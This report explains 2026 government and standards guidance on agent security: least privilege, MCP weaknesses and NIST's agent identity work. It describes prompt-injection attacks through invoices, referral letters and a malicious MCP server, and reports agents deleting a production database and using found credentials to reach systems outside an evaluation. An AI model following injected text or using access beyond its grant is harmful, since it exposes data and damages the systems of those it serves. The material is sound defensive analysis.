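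Current systems fall short of that standard. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an agent's authority as fixed when it is issued and invisible to the component that plans the agent's actions. The paper also notes that organisations rarely achieve least privilege. An agent that cannot see its permissions cannot plan a task around them, so it may discover a limit only when a service refuses its request.

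The agencies advise replacing permanent credentials with temporary ones that expire when the job is complete. High-impact or privileged actions should require "just-in-time" credentials, issued only when the agent needs them, and fresh cryptographic proof of identity before each call. A central decision point should check identity and authorization for every request. The agencies also recommend signed commands, integrity checks on task definitions, and attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running the expected, unmodified code. None of these checks stops a prompt injection by itself, since the agent's code and identity remain genuine. The agencies recommend filters and input checks against injection, and say these can partially mitigate many common risks.

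The agencies recommend requiring human approval before an agent takes high-impact actions, such as resetting systems, deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions require approval. A person should also review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. For moderate-stakes actions, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, and for high-stakes actions, a person's approval as well. Approval by agents alone seems a weak safeguard if they all run on the same model and read the same malicious text. The agencies themselves list exploiting consensus mechanisms as one way to attack a group of agents.

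Operators should allow agents to use only approved tools and versions, and should verify them regularly. Tool descriptions should follow a standard format without persuasive language, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. If an agent behaves unexpectedly, the system should automatically restrict its permissions.

The recommendation on sub-agents and delegation is harder to interpret. Under it, organisations should prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges or starting "unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". A grant chain is a record of who passed which permission to whom. The wording could ban unapproved delegation altogether or allow it with an expiry time and a record. It is also unclear whether the expiry and record conditions apply to an agent that changes its own privileges. A cautious operator would ban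 self-modification outright and require approval, an expiry time and a record for every delegation.

The agencies recommend logging almost everything an agent does, including its prompts, tool calls, memory use, internal reasoning, decisions and actions, as well as the information it retrieves and any changes to identities and privileges. Agents should have no write access to these logs, so separate software has to keep them. The agencies acknowledge that the logs become very large and repetitive, and they recommend storage-efficient methods. They also warn that the sensitive information an agent collects makes it an attractive target. A full log of prompts and retrieved documents would presumably attract attackers for the same reason.

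### What is firm and what is left to judgement

The agencies word some points as rules and leave others to each organisation.

| Subject | Firm advice | Left to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Never broad or unrestricted | How finely to divide permissions |
| Tasks | Only low-risk and non-sensitive ones | What counts as low-risk, and when to extend an agent's duties |
| Identity | A distinct identity with unique keys for each agent | Which identity technology to use |
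| Duration | Credentials expire when the job is complete | When a continuously running agent's "job" ends |
| Approval | A person approves high-impact actions beforehand | Which actions qualify, who approves them and what that person sees |
| Logging | Record all of an agent's operations | How long to keep the records |

Because of these gaps, quite different systems could follow the same advice. One company might give its agent a new credential for each invoice, while another might treat a month of invoices as one job and issue a single credential for it. Both credentials would expire when the job was complete, but a thief could use the second for weeks.

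### An illustration: an accounts-payable agent

The following invented example is not from the guidance. Every weekday morning, a manufacturer's agent reads new supplier invoices, matches them with purchase orders, checks the bank details against the supplier records and enters the payments. It has been working under the accounts-payable clerk's role, which has 12 permissions, but the task needs only four.

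| Permission | Does the task need it? | Result of applying the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | Yes | The agent keeps it during each run |
| Read purchase orders | Yes | The agent keeps it during each run |
| Read supplier records | Yes | The agent keeps it during each run |
| Enter payments | Yes | The agent gets it only after a person approves the payments |
| Approve payments | No | Removed, and finance staff keep it |
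| Change supplier records, including bank details | No | Removed |
| Change purchase orders | No | Removed |
| Send email from the invoice mailbox | No | Removed |
| Delete messages from the invoice mailbox | No | Removed |
| Read contracts | No | Removed |
| Read payroll records | No | Removed |
| Delete entries from the accounting log | No | Removed |

The company gives the agent its own identity and a credential that covers the three reading permissions and expires at the end of the run. The agent uses this credential to prepare a list of proposed payments. After a member of the finance staff approves the list, the system issues a second credential that is valid only for those payments.

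Limiting the time reduces access more than removing the eight permissions does. Suppose the agent works for 20 minutes a day on 22 days a month, or 440 minutes a month. Under the clerk's role, it held 12 permissions for all 43,200 minutes of a 30-day month, or 518,400 permission-minutes. Removing eight permissions without limiting the time would have left 172,800. Limiting the remaining four to 440 minutes leaves 1,760, about 0.3 percent of the original total.

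The log records each credential, the invoices and orders that the agent read, its list of proposed payments, who approved the list and the payments that followed. It also records refused requests. If an invoice contains a hidden instruction to replace a supplier's bank details, the agent may try to follow it, but the system refuses because the agent can no longer change supplier records. The system can then alert staff and automatically restrict the agent's remaining permissions.

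Even with those permissions removed, a dishonest supplier with an order worth $18,000 could send an invoice for $48,000 and hide text in it that leads the agent to report a match. Only the person who approves the list could then stop the payment. That person may well approve it if the list shows only suppliers' names and amounts, but would probably notice the difference if the list showed the order value next to the invoice amount. The agencies recommend the approval step without specifying what the approver should see.

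It is also doubtful whether this agent should handle payments at all. Bank details are sensitive and a payment can be hard to reverse, so the rule about low-risk tasks, read literally, would probably exclude payments. The company could give the agent only the three permissions it needs for matching and have a clerk enter the payments. If the agencies mean low-risk tasks as a starting point, the company could run the agent this way for several months, compare its matches with the clerk's, and only then decide whether to add the fourth permission.

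### Criticism

Some of the published criticism comes from people at security companies, who have a commercial interest in the subject. In May 2026, Information Security Buzz quoted one of them, Steven Swift, managing director of Suzu Labs, who objected that the British centre's blog post listed "legacy security best practices" instead of measures specific to agents. He agreed that agents should follow the older practices as a minimum. The agencies argue in the guidance that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems and that organisations should manage their risks within existing security frameworks. Swift's objection applies more to the blog post than to the full guidance, which also includes measures designed for agents, such as comparing an agent's current goals with an approved version and removing persuasive language from tool descriptions.

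Swift also wants software to check a model's output at every intermediate stage and stop the process if a check fails. The agencies recommend much the same. They want controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, and they want the system to stop and ask a person by default in uncertain cases.

Rajeev Raghunarayan of Averlon argued that network access deserves as much attention as identity and permissions, since an agent that cannot complete a task may download scripts or tools from the internet. The agencies address this only in scattered places. They mention the danger of loading new packages and recommend sandboxes (isolated environments) and human approval for outbound network traffic, but none of the ten measures under "Privileges and authentication" mentions network access. The accounts-payable example has the same gap. Its 12 permissions cover only company records, so an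 operator would have to add a separate limit on connecting to outside websites.

Swift was more sceptical about accountability, saying that the person responsible for an agent can easily blame the AI when something fails, as long as reasonable-looking safeguards were in place. The agencies tell organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly and to define legal accountability in their policies. This identifies who must answer for a failure, but it doesn't prevent that person from blaming the AI. In the accounts-payable case, the finance employee who approved the $48,000 payment could say that the agent had reported a match, and the log would show that it had.

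The number of recommendations, 108, is a practical difficulty, and the agencies neither rank them nor estimate their cost. Removing eight unused permissions is probably cheap, but cryptographic attestation or a second set of agents to check the first may be expensive. Mondaq advises companies to weigh the recommendations against other business priorities, the pace of innovation and their own tolerance for risk. ASD's ACSC labels its announcement as content for government and for large organisations and infrastructure, so smaller companies may not be the main audience. The appendix comes closest to setting an order of priority, because its 18 measures are to be taken before any agent is introduced. The agencies' general answer on cost is that organisations should put resilience, reversibility and the containment of risk ahead of efficiency gains until security practices and standards mature.

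The agencies don't explain why they leave so much to each organisation, but they say that immature standards and gaps in security tools add to the risks of agents. They also warn that the limits of current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. This undermines their advice on phased deployment, because they tell operators to use continuous evaluation to decide when to extend an agent's access, while acknowledging that those evaluations can miss critical problems. An operator can partly compensate by extending access first to actions that are easy to reverse.

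Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice on 20 August after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The centre was still developing the formal guidance that will replace it, which may be more detailed.

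## The NSA's guidance on the Model Context Protocol

On 20 May 2026, twenty days after it announced the six-agency guidance, the NSA released advice on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way to connect agents to tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced MCP in November 2024. It later gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, according to the project's blog, Model Context Protocol. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that by July 2026 developers were downloading MCP software kits more than 400 million times a month.

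The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) is a 17-page information sheet from the agency's AI centre. As of December 2026, it is voluntary guidance. The NSA wrote it for national security systems, the Pentagon and defence companies, though most of its examples come from commercial software. It concludes that MCP's security depends more on careful implementation than on guarantees in the protocol. The NSA assessed the November 2025 version of MCP, which a major revision has since replaced.

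### How the protocol works

MCP has three main parts. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat assistant. A client inside the host manages the connection to a server, which is a program that offers tools and can run on the same computer or elsewhere on a network.

Suppose a receptionist in a hospital's cardiology department asks an assistant to find a patient an appointment. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the current specification, the exchange goes as follows:

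1. The client asks the server for a list of its tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which defines the inputs the tool accepts.
2. The host gives the model this list and the receptionist's request, and the model proposes a call, such as a search of the cardiology schedule.
3. The host may show the proposed call to the receptionist and let her refuse it.
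4. The client sends the call to the server, which queries the hospital's records system and returns the result.

The model reads the tool descriptions before it selects a tool, so whoever writes a server writes part of the text that guides the model, including when it uses other servers' tools.

### Who decides what a call may do

The specification uses "must" for requirements that conforming software has to meet and "should" for recommendations that developers may depart from. Several decisions that limit an agent are recommendations or are left to whoever builds or runs the software.

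| Decision | Who makes it | What the specification says |
|---|---|---|
| Which servers the agent can use | The user or the host's operator | Left to them |
| Whether callers need an access token | The server's developer | Authorization is optional |
| What a token allows | The authorization server, usually after the user consents | Clients should request only what they need |
| Which tools the client sees | The server | The list may depend on the caller's token |
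| Whether a person can stop a call | The host's developer | A person should always be able to |
| Whether the server carries out a call | The server's developer | The server must have "proper access controls" |

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) bases its token rules on OAuth, the system many apps use to ask for access to a user's account. The client first sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and indicates where to get a token and which scopes the request needs. A scope is a named permission, such as "files:read". After the user approves access in a browser, the authorization server issues the token. If a later call needs another scope, the server refuses it and indicates which scope is missing, and the client can then request it.

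Each token is valid for one server. The client must name that server when it requests the token, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing the client's token on to the system behind it. The server needs a separate token for that system. These rules prevent a malicious server from reusing a token elsewhere, but they also mean the hospital's records system never receives the receptionist's token. Unless the server obtains a token tied to her, the server itself must enforce the limits on what she may see.

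These rules cover servers that communicate over HTTP, the protocol used for web traffic. A local server that exchanges data directly with the host should instead take its credentials from its environment, for example from a key stored in the computer's settings, but this does not limit what the key allows.

### The weaknesses the NSA names

The NSA begins with access control. It says that many MCP implementations have no authentication, and that those with it often don't separate the rights to create, read, update and delete data. The agency gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how common these problems are.

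The NSA is also concerned about implicit trust, where one component accepts another's output without checking it. Security engineers place a trust boundary between components that deserve different levels of trust, and check whatever crosses it. In MCP systems, one agent's output often becomes another's input, so a hidden instruction can pass through several agents that each treat it as legitimate. An attacker can also misuse an agent by preparing its context. For example, an earlier email may change how a travel assistant interprets a request, so someone who controls that email can influence what the assistant does. The NSA cites an industry draft on closely related concerns, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026).

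Serialization converts structured data into a form that software can send and the recipient can rebuild. The NSA warns that MCP implementations often do this without strict checks, so a message may carry executable code or instructions for a model. A strict schema is better at blocking code than at blocking instructions. It can reject a command where a tool expects a date, but a field for a patient's comments has to accept ordinary sentences, which can contain a prompt injection.

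Approval is another weak point because a server that a user has approved once can later change what it does or which data it uses, often without anyone approving the change. The NSA makes no separate recommendation on renewing approval. Its closest advice is to keep an inventory of MCP agents and tools with their versions, which would help an organisation notice some changes.

The NSA also objects that MCP's core specification mandates nothing about how long tokens last or how to renew and revoke them. That is slightly too strong for the current text, which requires authorization servers to replace refresh tokens (credentials for obtaining new access tokens) for apps that can't store a secret securely. This rule probably predates the NSA's sheet, because Model Context Protocol (2026) doesn't list it among the changes since November 2025. The specification still only recommends short-lived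 access tokens.

The remaining weaknesses are careless configuration, inconsistent behaviour between implementations, missing audit logs and requests that exhaust a server's resources.

### Why patching one component is not enough

The NSA wants changes throughout a system's life, from the design of the protocol to long-term monitoring, to address the risks of autonomous tool use, implicit trust and shared context. It says that organisations should not view these risks as isolated problems to patch "at the interface or endpoint level".

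In one of the guidance's examples, researchers connected a host to two servers, a trusted one with access to WhatsApp messages and a malicious one. The malicious server's tool description manipulated the client into exposing the messages through the trusted server without notifying the user. To avoid suspicion, the malicious server presented a harmless description at installation and changed it after its second use. The trusted server had no obvious bug to patch, because the request it received from its own client looked valid. The danger came from giving the same model text from both servers.

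Tool names can cause a similar problem. Two servers may each offer a tool called "search", and some clients cannot specify which one to call. An attacker can exploit this to run malicious code in place of the intended tool, even if that tool has no flaw.

Other weaknesses are ordinary bugs. A flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers during development, let attackers run code remotely, and version 0.14.1 fixed it. The NSA therefore recommends tracking and patching vulnerabilities as well as taking measures for the whole system.

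### What the NSA recommends

The NSA's guidance lists access control first among the weaknesses, but none of its nine recommendations is mainly about authentication or authorization. Advice on both is spread across several of the recommendations.

The agency tells organisations to scan their networks for MCP servers that are unapproved or accept connections without a login. It also recommends cryptographically signing sensitive messages and adding an expiry time and protection against replay. MCP doesn't provide such signatures, so the client and server would both have to support the same extension. A signature shows which component sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but like the identity checks in the six-agency guidance, it does not stop prompt injection.

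The NSA's authorization guidance applies least privilege to the server process. Operators should explicitly deny the server access to any files, data or internal networks it doesn't need. Every tool should work within strict limits, whether it runs a command, queries a database or contacts an outside service. Organisations should be cautious about letting agents discover new tools automatically unless something checks where the tools come from or whether the agent may use them.

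The NSA also recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data. Weather tools can share an area with other tools that use public data, while tools for health or financial records belong in separate, controlled areas. The agency advises organisations to choose actively maintained servers, because many popular ones no longer receive updates.

The NSA advises operators to isolate each tool in a sandbox provided by the operating system and to route outgoing connections through a filter that permits only specified addresses and methods. It prefers local servers for private data, to reduce leaks. But if "local" means on the user's own computer, MCP's token rules may not apply. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that local servers run with the same privileges as the client, so the sandbox becomes the main limit on what they can do.

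The NSA wants systems to check every tool's inputs against expected ranges and context, and to treat every output as untrusted. Its suggested filters include scans for forbidden keywords, though an attacker could probably evade these scans by rewording an instruction. The agency acknowledges that security proxies designed for MCP are immature and advises using them cautiously.

Logs should record every tool and model call with its exact parameters and the identities involved. Where feasible, they should also include a cryptographic hash of the result, a short fingerprint for detecting later changes. The NSA recommends sending these records to the organisation's existing security monitoring system.

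### One call through an over-privileged server

The hospital example can show how these measures work together. Suppose the hospital has six departments, each with an appointment schedule and a set of clinical notes. Reading and writing each of these require separate permissions, so there are 24 in total. The receptionist has two, for reading and writing the cardiology schedule. To save time, the developer gave the MCP server a single credential with all 24.

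The receptionist uploads a referral letter containing a hidden instruction for the assistant to look up another patient's notes and include them in the appointment confirmation. The model proposes the call, and the client sends it with her token. The server confirms that the token is genuine, current and meant for this server. If the developer added no further check, the server queries the records system under its own credential. The records system returns the notes because the server is allowed to read them, which makes the server a confused deputy even though every token was valid.

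The NSA's recommendation to constrain tool execution limits the damage most directly. If the server's credential covered only the six schedules, it would have 12 permissions and the records system would not release the notes. Separating tools by sensitivity leads to the same design, with one server for schedules and another for notes that only clinicians' assistants can use. The schedule server could still change other departments' schedules on the receptionist's behalf. To prevent that, it could obtain a separate token from the records system for each user, and the receptionist's token would carry two permissions. Even then, hidden text could make the assistant cancel a cardiology appointment.

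The developer could instead keep the broad credential and have the server check each user's rights before every query. This meets the specification's requirement for access controls, but forgetting the check in a single tool would expose all the notes. A narrow credential would still protect them if the developer made that mistake.

The outgoing filter might not help here, because the hospital has to let appointment confirmations through. Logging would help afterwards if the server records the receptionist's identity, because the records system's own log would show only the server's account.

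The NSA describes a slightly different, real case involving GitHub, a site where developers store code. Users gave MCP tools blanket access to act on their behalf, so malicious or compromised tools could copy material from private code repositories into public ones. The credential gave the tools no more access than the user had, but far more than the task needed. Giving each user a separate token would not have solved this unless each token was also limited to particular repositories or operations.

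### What has changed since May 2026

MCP's maintainers settled the content of the next version on 21 May, the day after the NSA released its sheet (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and published the final version on 28 July. Its changes are therefore unlikely to be a response to the NSA, although several affect problems the agency raised. Two important protections came in earlier versions. Clients have had to name the server a token is for since the June 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and the November 2025 version added step-by-step consent to further scopes (Model Context Protocol, 2025, change list).

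The July version removes sessions from the protocol, along with the session IDs that attackers could steal. Each request now contains everything the server needs to process it. A server that has to keep information between calls, such as a half-finished booking, issues an identifier that the model includes in later calls. Attackers might steal or guess these identifiers too, so servers must not accept them as proof of identity.

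The revision also changes how servers request information. The NSA had complained that MCP reverses the usual pattern by having servers query clients or act for them. The client makes the request in an ordinary tool call, but earlier versions also let servers send their own requests. A server now has to wait for a call and return a list of what it needs, and the client repeats the call with the answers. Users should no longer receive prompts unrelated to anything they or their agents started.

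Clients must now check the authorization server's identity whenever the server's response includes it, and may not reuse their registration credentials with a different server. Both rules make it harder for a malicious authorization server to obtain credentials meant for a legitimate one, but neither reduces the permissions of an overly broad token.

One clarification may work against least privilege. When a call needs another scope, the client requests it along with every scope it requested before. This saves the user from approving the same access repeatedly, but an agent that needs write access once may still have it hours later. No step removes a scope when the agent has finished with it, whereas the six-agency guidance recommends revoking elevated rights as soon as a subtask ends.

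Monitoring has become easier in some respects. HTTP request headers now include the names of the operation and the tool, so a gateway can block a particular tool without reading the whole message. The specification also standardises the identifiers that connect records of one call across several systems. It deprecates MCP's own logging feature and directs developers to general-purpose logging tools. Organisations still have to build their own audit trails, though these changes help.

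An optional extension, now stable, also lets companies manage access to MCP servers centrally through their employee login system. In the core protocol, authorization is still optional and human approval is still only recommended. According to the specification, the protocol still cannot enforce consent, privacy or tool safety by itself, as TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports.

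The largest gap concerns agents that work when no user is present. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) write in *The New MCP Roadmap* that MCP authorization depends on a person approving access in a browser, while callers are increasingly agents running in the cloud. Many existing servers instead rely on pasted keys and long-lived tokens, according to the November roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The maintainers plan to let agents identify themselves and pass narrower permissions to sub-agents. They also want to finish a method that ties a token to a cryptographic key, so that a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. The next version, first planned for December 2026, is now due on 30 March 2027, and the maintainers have not promised that it will include any of these changes.

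## NIST's project on identity and authorization for agents

MCP's maintainers still have to work out how an agent should identify itself when no user is present, and how it can pass narrower permissions to another agent. NIST is studying both problems at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products and publishes the designs. The project's three main texts so far are a concept paper from February 2026, which is a draft for public comment, and two blog posts from August and October. As of December 2026, none is binding, and NIST has not yet published the practice guide it plans as the project's final product.

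NIST mainly argues that organisations should manage agents with the identity standards they already use for people and conventional software. This works fairly well for one agent inside one company, but it is harder when an agent passes work to another agent or when a member of the public sends an agent to a company's website.

### The concept paper

The concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed the project and invited comments from 5 February to 2 April. NIST held a separate consultation for its wider programme on agent security. Much of the paper consists of questions, including what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how to issue and revoke its keys, and how to apply least privilege when an operator can't fully predict what the agent will need to do.

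Another question is whether an agent's identity should be permanent or change with each task. A permanent identity would let an operator track an agent's behaviour over months, and the agent could still receive short-lived permissions for each task.

The paper also raises the problem of data that becomes more sensitive when an agent combines it. Suppose an employee is allowed to see which of her company's leases are ending and which teams are moving offices. Together, the two lists reveal an unannounced plan to close a site. Each request the agent makes for her is permitted, but the combined answer may not be, and a system that checks requests one at a time would miss the problem.

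Booth and colleagues limit the first stage to agents that companies and agencies run themselves, because these organisations can observe and control both the agents and the systems the agents use. The possible test cases are office work (such as managing calendars), security analysis, and software development. For now, the project excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. It also excludes systems that only answer questions, including those that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents for a model to use in its answer.

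NIST's project would look at how to tell agents from people, authorise them, link them to the users they work for and log their actions. It would also track where an agent's prompts and data come from and use that information to decide what the agent is allowed to do. For example, an agent that has just read an email from outside the company might need a person's approval before sending messages. This would achieve part of Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy problem, which was to tie each request to the authority of whoever made it. But the record would show only that the agent had read outside text, not whether the model was following it.

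The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of a conference talk, Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

### Five practices NIST warns against

In *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post of 27 August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, two of the concept paper's four authors, draw on the comments and warn against five common ways of setting up or supervising agents. Security specialists have known about most of these problems for decades, but agents make them worse.

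People often give an agent their own username and password. The service then can't tell whether the person or the agent made a purchase or opened a record. This matters most for payments and health data, which require non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that nobody can credibly deny an action they took.

NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. Companies can do much of this for their own agents with existing standards. But an online shop has little or no control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it apart from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is in the early stages of developing agent credentials linked to a user's identity. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

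Another shortcut is to give agents long-lived API keys. An API key is a fixed string of characters that a program sends to gain access to a service. It doesn't prove who is sending it, and it often gives access to the whole service. Agents send these keys across networks and tools, and people leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs, where others can copy them. NIST recommends short-lived tokens that allow a narrow set of actions on one service, and points out that the technology already exists.

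Some services accept only fixed keys. For these, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends a proxy that holds the key and adds it to each request, so the agent never sees it. He warns in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) that a proxy that adds the key to any request becomes a confused deputy. The operator has to limit which agents may use the proxy and which addresses it may contact. If all the agents share one key behind the proxy, the service's logs won't show which agent made each request.

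Excess permissions are the third practice on NIST's list. Companies have long struggled with overly broad roles and employees who keep old permissions when they change jobs. Agents add to the danger because they work faster than people and may try several routes to a goal, using tools or data that nobody expected. In May 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, came across mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the company's production database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems*.

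NIST cautions that even a tightly restricted agent may look for ways around its limits, such as using orphaned credentials, which still work although nobody is responsible for them. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation found working credentials for Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and gained access to systems outside the evaluation. An operator who checks only the permissions of the agent's own account would miss this kind of access. NIST therefore recommends managing credentials properly across the whole organisation as well as restricting the agent.

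NIST also objects to running an agent on someone's computer with that person's full rights. Many developers prefer to work locally, and other staff use local agents to prepare spreadsheets and presentations. The agent starts with all the access of the account it runs under, so the user doesn't have to hand over a password. The computer records the agent's commands as the user's, and the company can't easily keep a central register of agents spread across employees' laptops. NIST accepts that people will continue to run agents locally, and it recommends a sandbox and a secure "harness", the software that surrounds the model and carries out its tool calls.

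### Why constant approval requests are on the list

Asking a person to approve an agent's use of a new tool or data source can make someone accountable for the decision, but NIST argues that an agent that asks too often trains its user to click "allow" without reading. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, 40 requests a day take 20 minutes, and someone with other work to do will probably start skipping the check.

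NIST compares this to "MFA bombing", in which an attacker sends login prompts to someone's phone until the person approves one. The comparison makes the argument plausible, although the post doesn't cite experiments on people who supervise agents. If anything, careless approval should be more likely with agents, because most of their requests come from work the user wants done, whereas someone who isn't trying to log in has a clear reason to refuse a login prompt.

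A careless approval also makes the log misleading, because the person named as authorising the action appears responsible for a decision they never really considered.

Elicitation, an MCP feature that lets an agent ask the user for more details about a task, carries a different risk. The agent could also ask for a password and then impersonate the user, which would bring back the problem of shared credentials. MCP's documentation warns against using the feature for sensitive information.

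NIST mentions one remedy called a "flight plan", a list of intended actions that the user approves in advance. A single approval could replace 40 separate ones. But the agent writes the plan before it has read the material, so it has to ask again if something unexpected comes up, unless the plan was loose enough to cover almost anything.

### What the standards do for an agent

NIST names several standards that could replace these practices. Each solves a different part of the problem, so an organisation would normally combine them.

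OAuth 2.0, which MCP also uses, lets an agent use an access token instead of the user's password. An agent that works for a whole company rather than one person can obtain a token in its own name.

Before issuing a token, the authorization server must identify the program requesting it. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives each running program a cryptographic identity. Software on the machine checks details such as the program's user account and executable file, then issues a short-lived credential, so the operator doesn't have to store a permanent key in the agent's files. SPIFFE only establishes identity, and other software must control what the agent may do. Several copies of an agent may also share one identity unless the operator sets them up separately.

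Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) protects tokens against theft. The agent's software creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps one private, and the authorization server ties the token to that pair. With every request, the software uses the private key to sign a short statement that includes the web address, the type of request and the time. A thief who copies only the token can't produce the signature. DPoP is one way to make a token "sender-constrained", meaning that it works only for the party that received it. DPoP doesn't help if an attacker also obtains the private key, or if hidden text leads the agent to misuse its own token.

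Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) make permissions more precise. An ordinary OAuth scope might be called "payments:write" and allow any payment. With RAR, the agent can request a structured permission to pay one supplier up to $200 from one account, and the user can see those details before approving. The service that receives the token still has to interpret and enforce those limits.

A Transaction Token is a short-lived, signed record of who started a request, which program made it and what it is for. A token service issues the record, which then travels with the request from one program to the next. Later programs can check the signature, so none of them can change the user or the purpose without detection. The specification is still in development and is meant for systems that trust the same issuer, so an agent that passes work to another company's agent would need an additional mechanism.

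AuthZEN comes from the OpenID Foundation, a group that develops login standards. It defines how software that enforces access rules communicates with software that decides whether to allow a request. The enforcing software sends the requester's identity, the action, the resource and any relevant circumstances, and receives a yes or no. A company can then apply one set of rules to its file store, calendar and MCP servers instead of writing separate rules into each. The decision depends on the accuracy of the information sent, so it matters whether the user's identity is preserved as the request passes between systems.

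The concept paper also lists standards for supporting tasks. OpenID Connect adds authentication to OAuth. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) creates and removes identities across many systems, which would help a company shut down an agent everywhere at once. Next Generation Access Control represents users, resources and rules as a connected graph, and can change permissions in response to particular events. Booth and colleagues consider it suitable for agents because it has built-in support for delegation and least privilege.

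### A delegation from a person to two agents

Thakker proposes a simple rule for an agent that works for one person. The agent keeps its own identity, each request also carries the person's identity, and the agent may do only what both are allowed to do. Least privilege adds a third limit, the needs of the task. Let U be the user's permissions, A the most the agent may ever do, and N what the task needs. The agent's effective permissions are then

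G = U ∩ A ∩ N

where the symbol ∩ means that a permission must belong to all three sets.

Suppose an insurer has 500 claims on file, and a claims handler is responsible for 40 of them. She may read those 40, add notes to them and close them. She asks an agent, the claims assistant, to compare a new claim for water damage with two earlier claims from the same address and to add a note about any overlap. The new claim and one of the earlier ones are hers. The other is with the fraud team, and she isn't allowed to read it.

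The insurer lets the claims assistant read and add notes to any file, but never close a claim. The assistant passes the reading to a document agent, which is good at interpreting scanned forms and may read any file but change nothing. The document agent's permissions must fall within those the assistant received, so they are calculated from the assistant's three permissions, not the handler's 120.

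| Set of permissions | Read | Add notes | Close | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The handler's own | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| The most the claims assistant may ever do | 500 | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Needed for the whole task | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| **Claims assistant's effective permissions** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| The most the document agent may ever do | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Needed for the reading | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
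| **Document agent's effective permissions** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The task needs four permissions, but the assistant gets only three because the handler can't pass on a permission she doesn't have. The assistant should report that it could not check one of the claims. If the task didn't limit its permissions, the assistant would hold 80, 77 of them unnecessary.

Someone or something still has to decide which permissions the task needs, a question Booth and colleagues left open in February. The assistant could propose the list itself, but hidden text in a claim file might then cause it to ask for more. The handler's own rights would still limit the damage, because the assistant could get at most 80 permissions, not the full 1,000.

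These limits work only if they reach the file service. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a blog post from the access-control company Permit.io, explains that the service at the end of such a chain often receives only the last agent's credential. Here, that would be the document agent's credential, which opens all 500 files.

| Question | If the service sees the whole chain | If it sees only the last credential |
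|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the files? | The handler, through the claims assistant | Unknown |
| How many files may the document agent read? | 2 | 500 |
| What happens to the request for the fraud team's file? | The service refuses it | The service returns the file |
| What happens if the handler loses her access during the task? | The service can refuse the next request | The document agent can continue |
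| Whom does the service's log name? | The handler and both agents | The document agent |

The handler could therefore receive a summary of a confidential fraud investigation without anyone attacking the system. Both agents did what she asked, and the document agent used a genuine credential. An investigator who looked only at the file service's log would not find her name.

Passing the handler's own token down the chain would preserve her identity, but would give both agents all 120 of her permissions. Help Net Security also reports Thakker's warning that every program that handles a forwarded token is another place where someone can steal it. A better design issues a new, narrower credential at each step. With the standards NIST names, one version could work like this:

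1. The claims assistant proves its identity with SPIFFE and asks for an OAuth token to act for the handler. A Rich Authorization Request lists the three files and the note.
2. The authorization server compares the request with the handler's rights and the assistant's limits. It leaves out the fraud team's file and uses DPoP to tie the token to the assistant's key.
3. A token service issues a Transaction Token that records the handler, the assistant and the two files. The assistant passes this to the document agent.
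4. The document agent requests the files using the Transaction Token and its own identity. For each file, the file service sends an AuthZEN query to the insurer's decision software, which approves only the two on the list.

The handler's permissions are not always the right limit for an agent. Thakker gives the example of an agent that sorts support tickets from every customer and doesn't work for any particular employee. It needs its own permissions, based on its job, such as reading the queue and changing labels. For an agent that changes a company's computer infrastructure, he would keep the engineer's identity attached and separate permission to propose a change from permission to apply it.

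### The ten design tenets

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), which NIST published on 27 October, sets out ten voluntary principles for agent identity systems. Booth wrote it with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. NIST calls on organisations to apply the principles according to the risk of an agent's transactions, its surroundings and the data and tools it can use.

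Biometric Update summarises the ten tenets as treating every agent as an accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for. The organisation should be able to trace each agent to whoever launched it. An agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved when the risks are higher. The system should keep the agent's permissions separate from its choices and record its actions in a log that the agent can't alter and that reveals any tampering.

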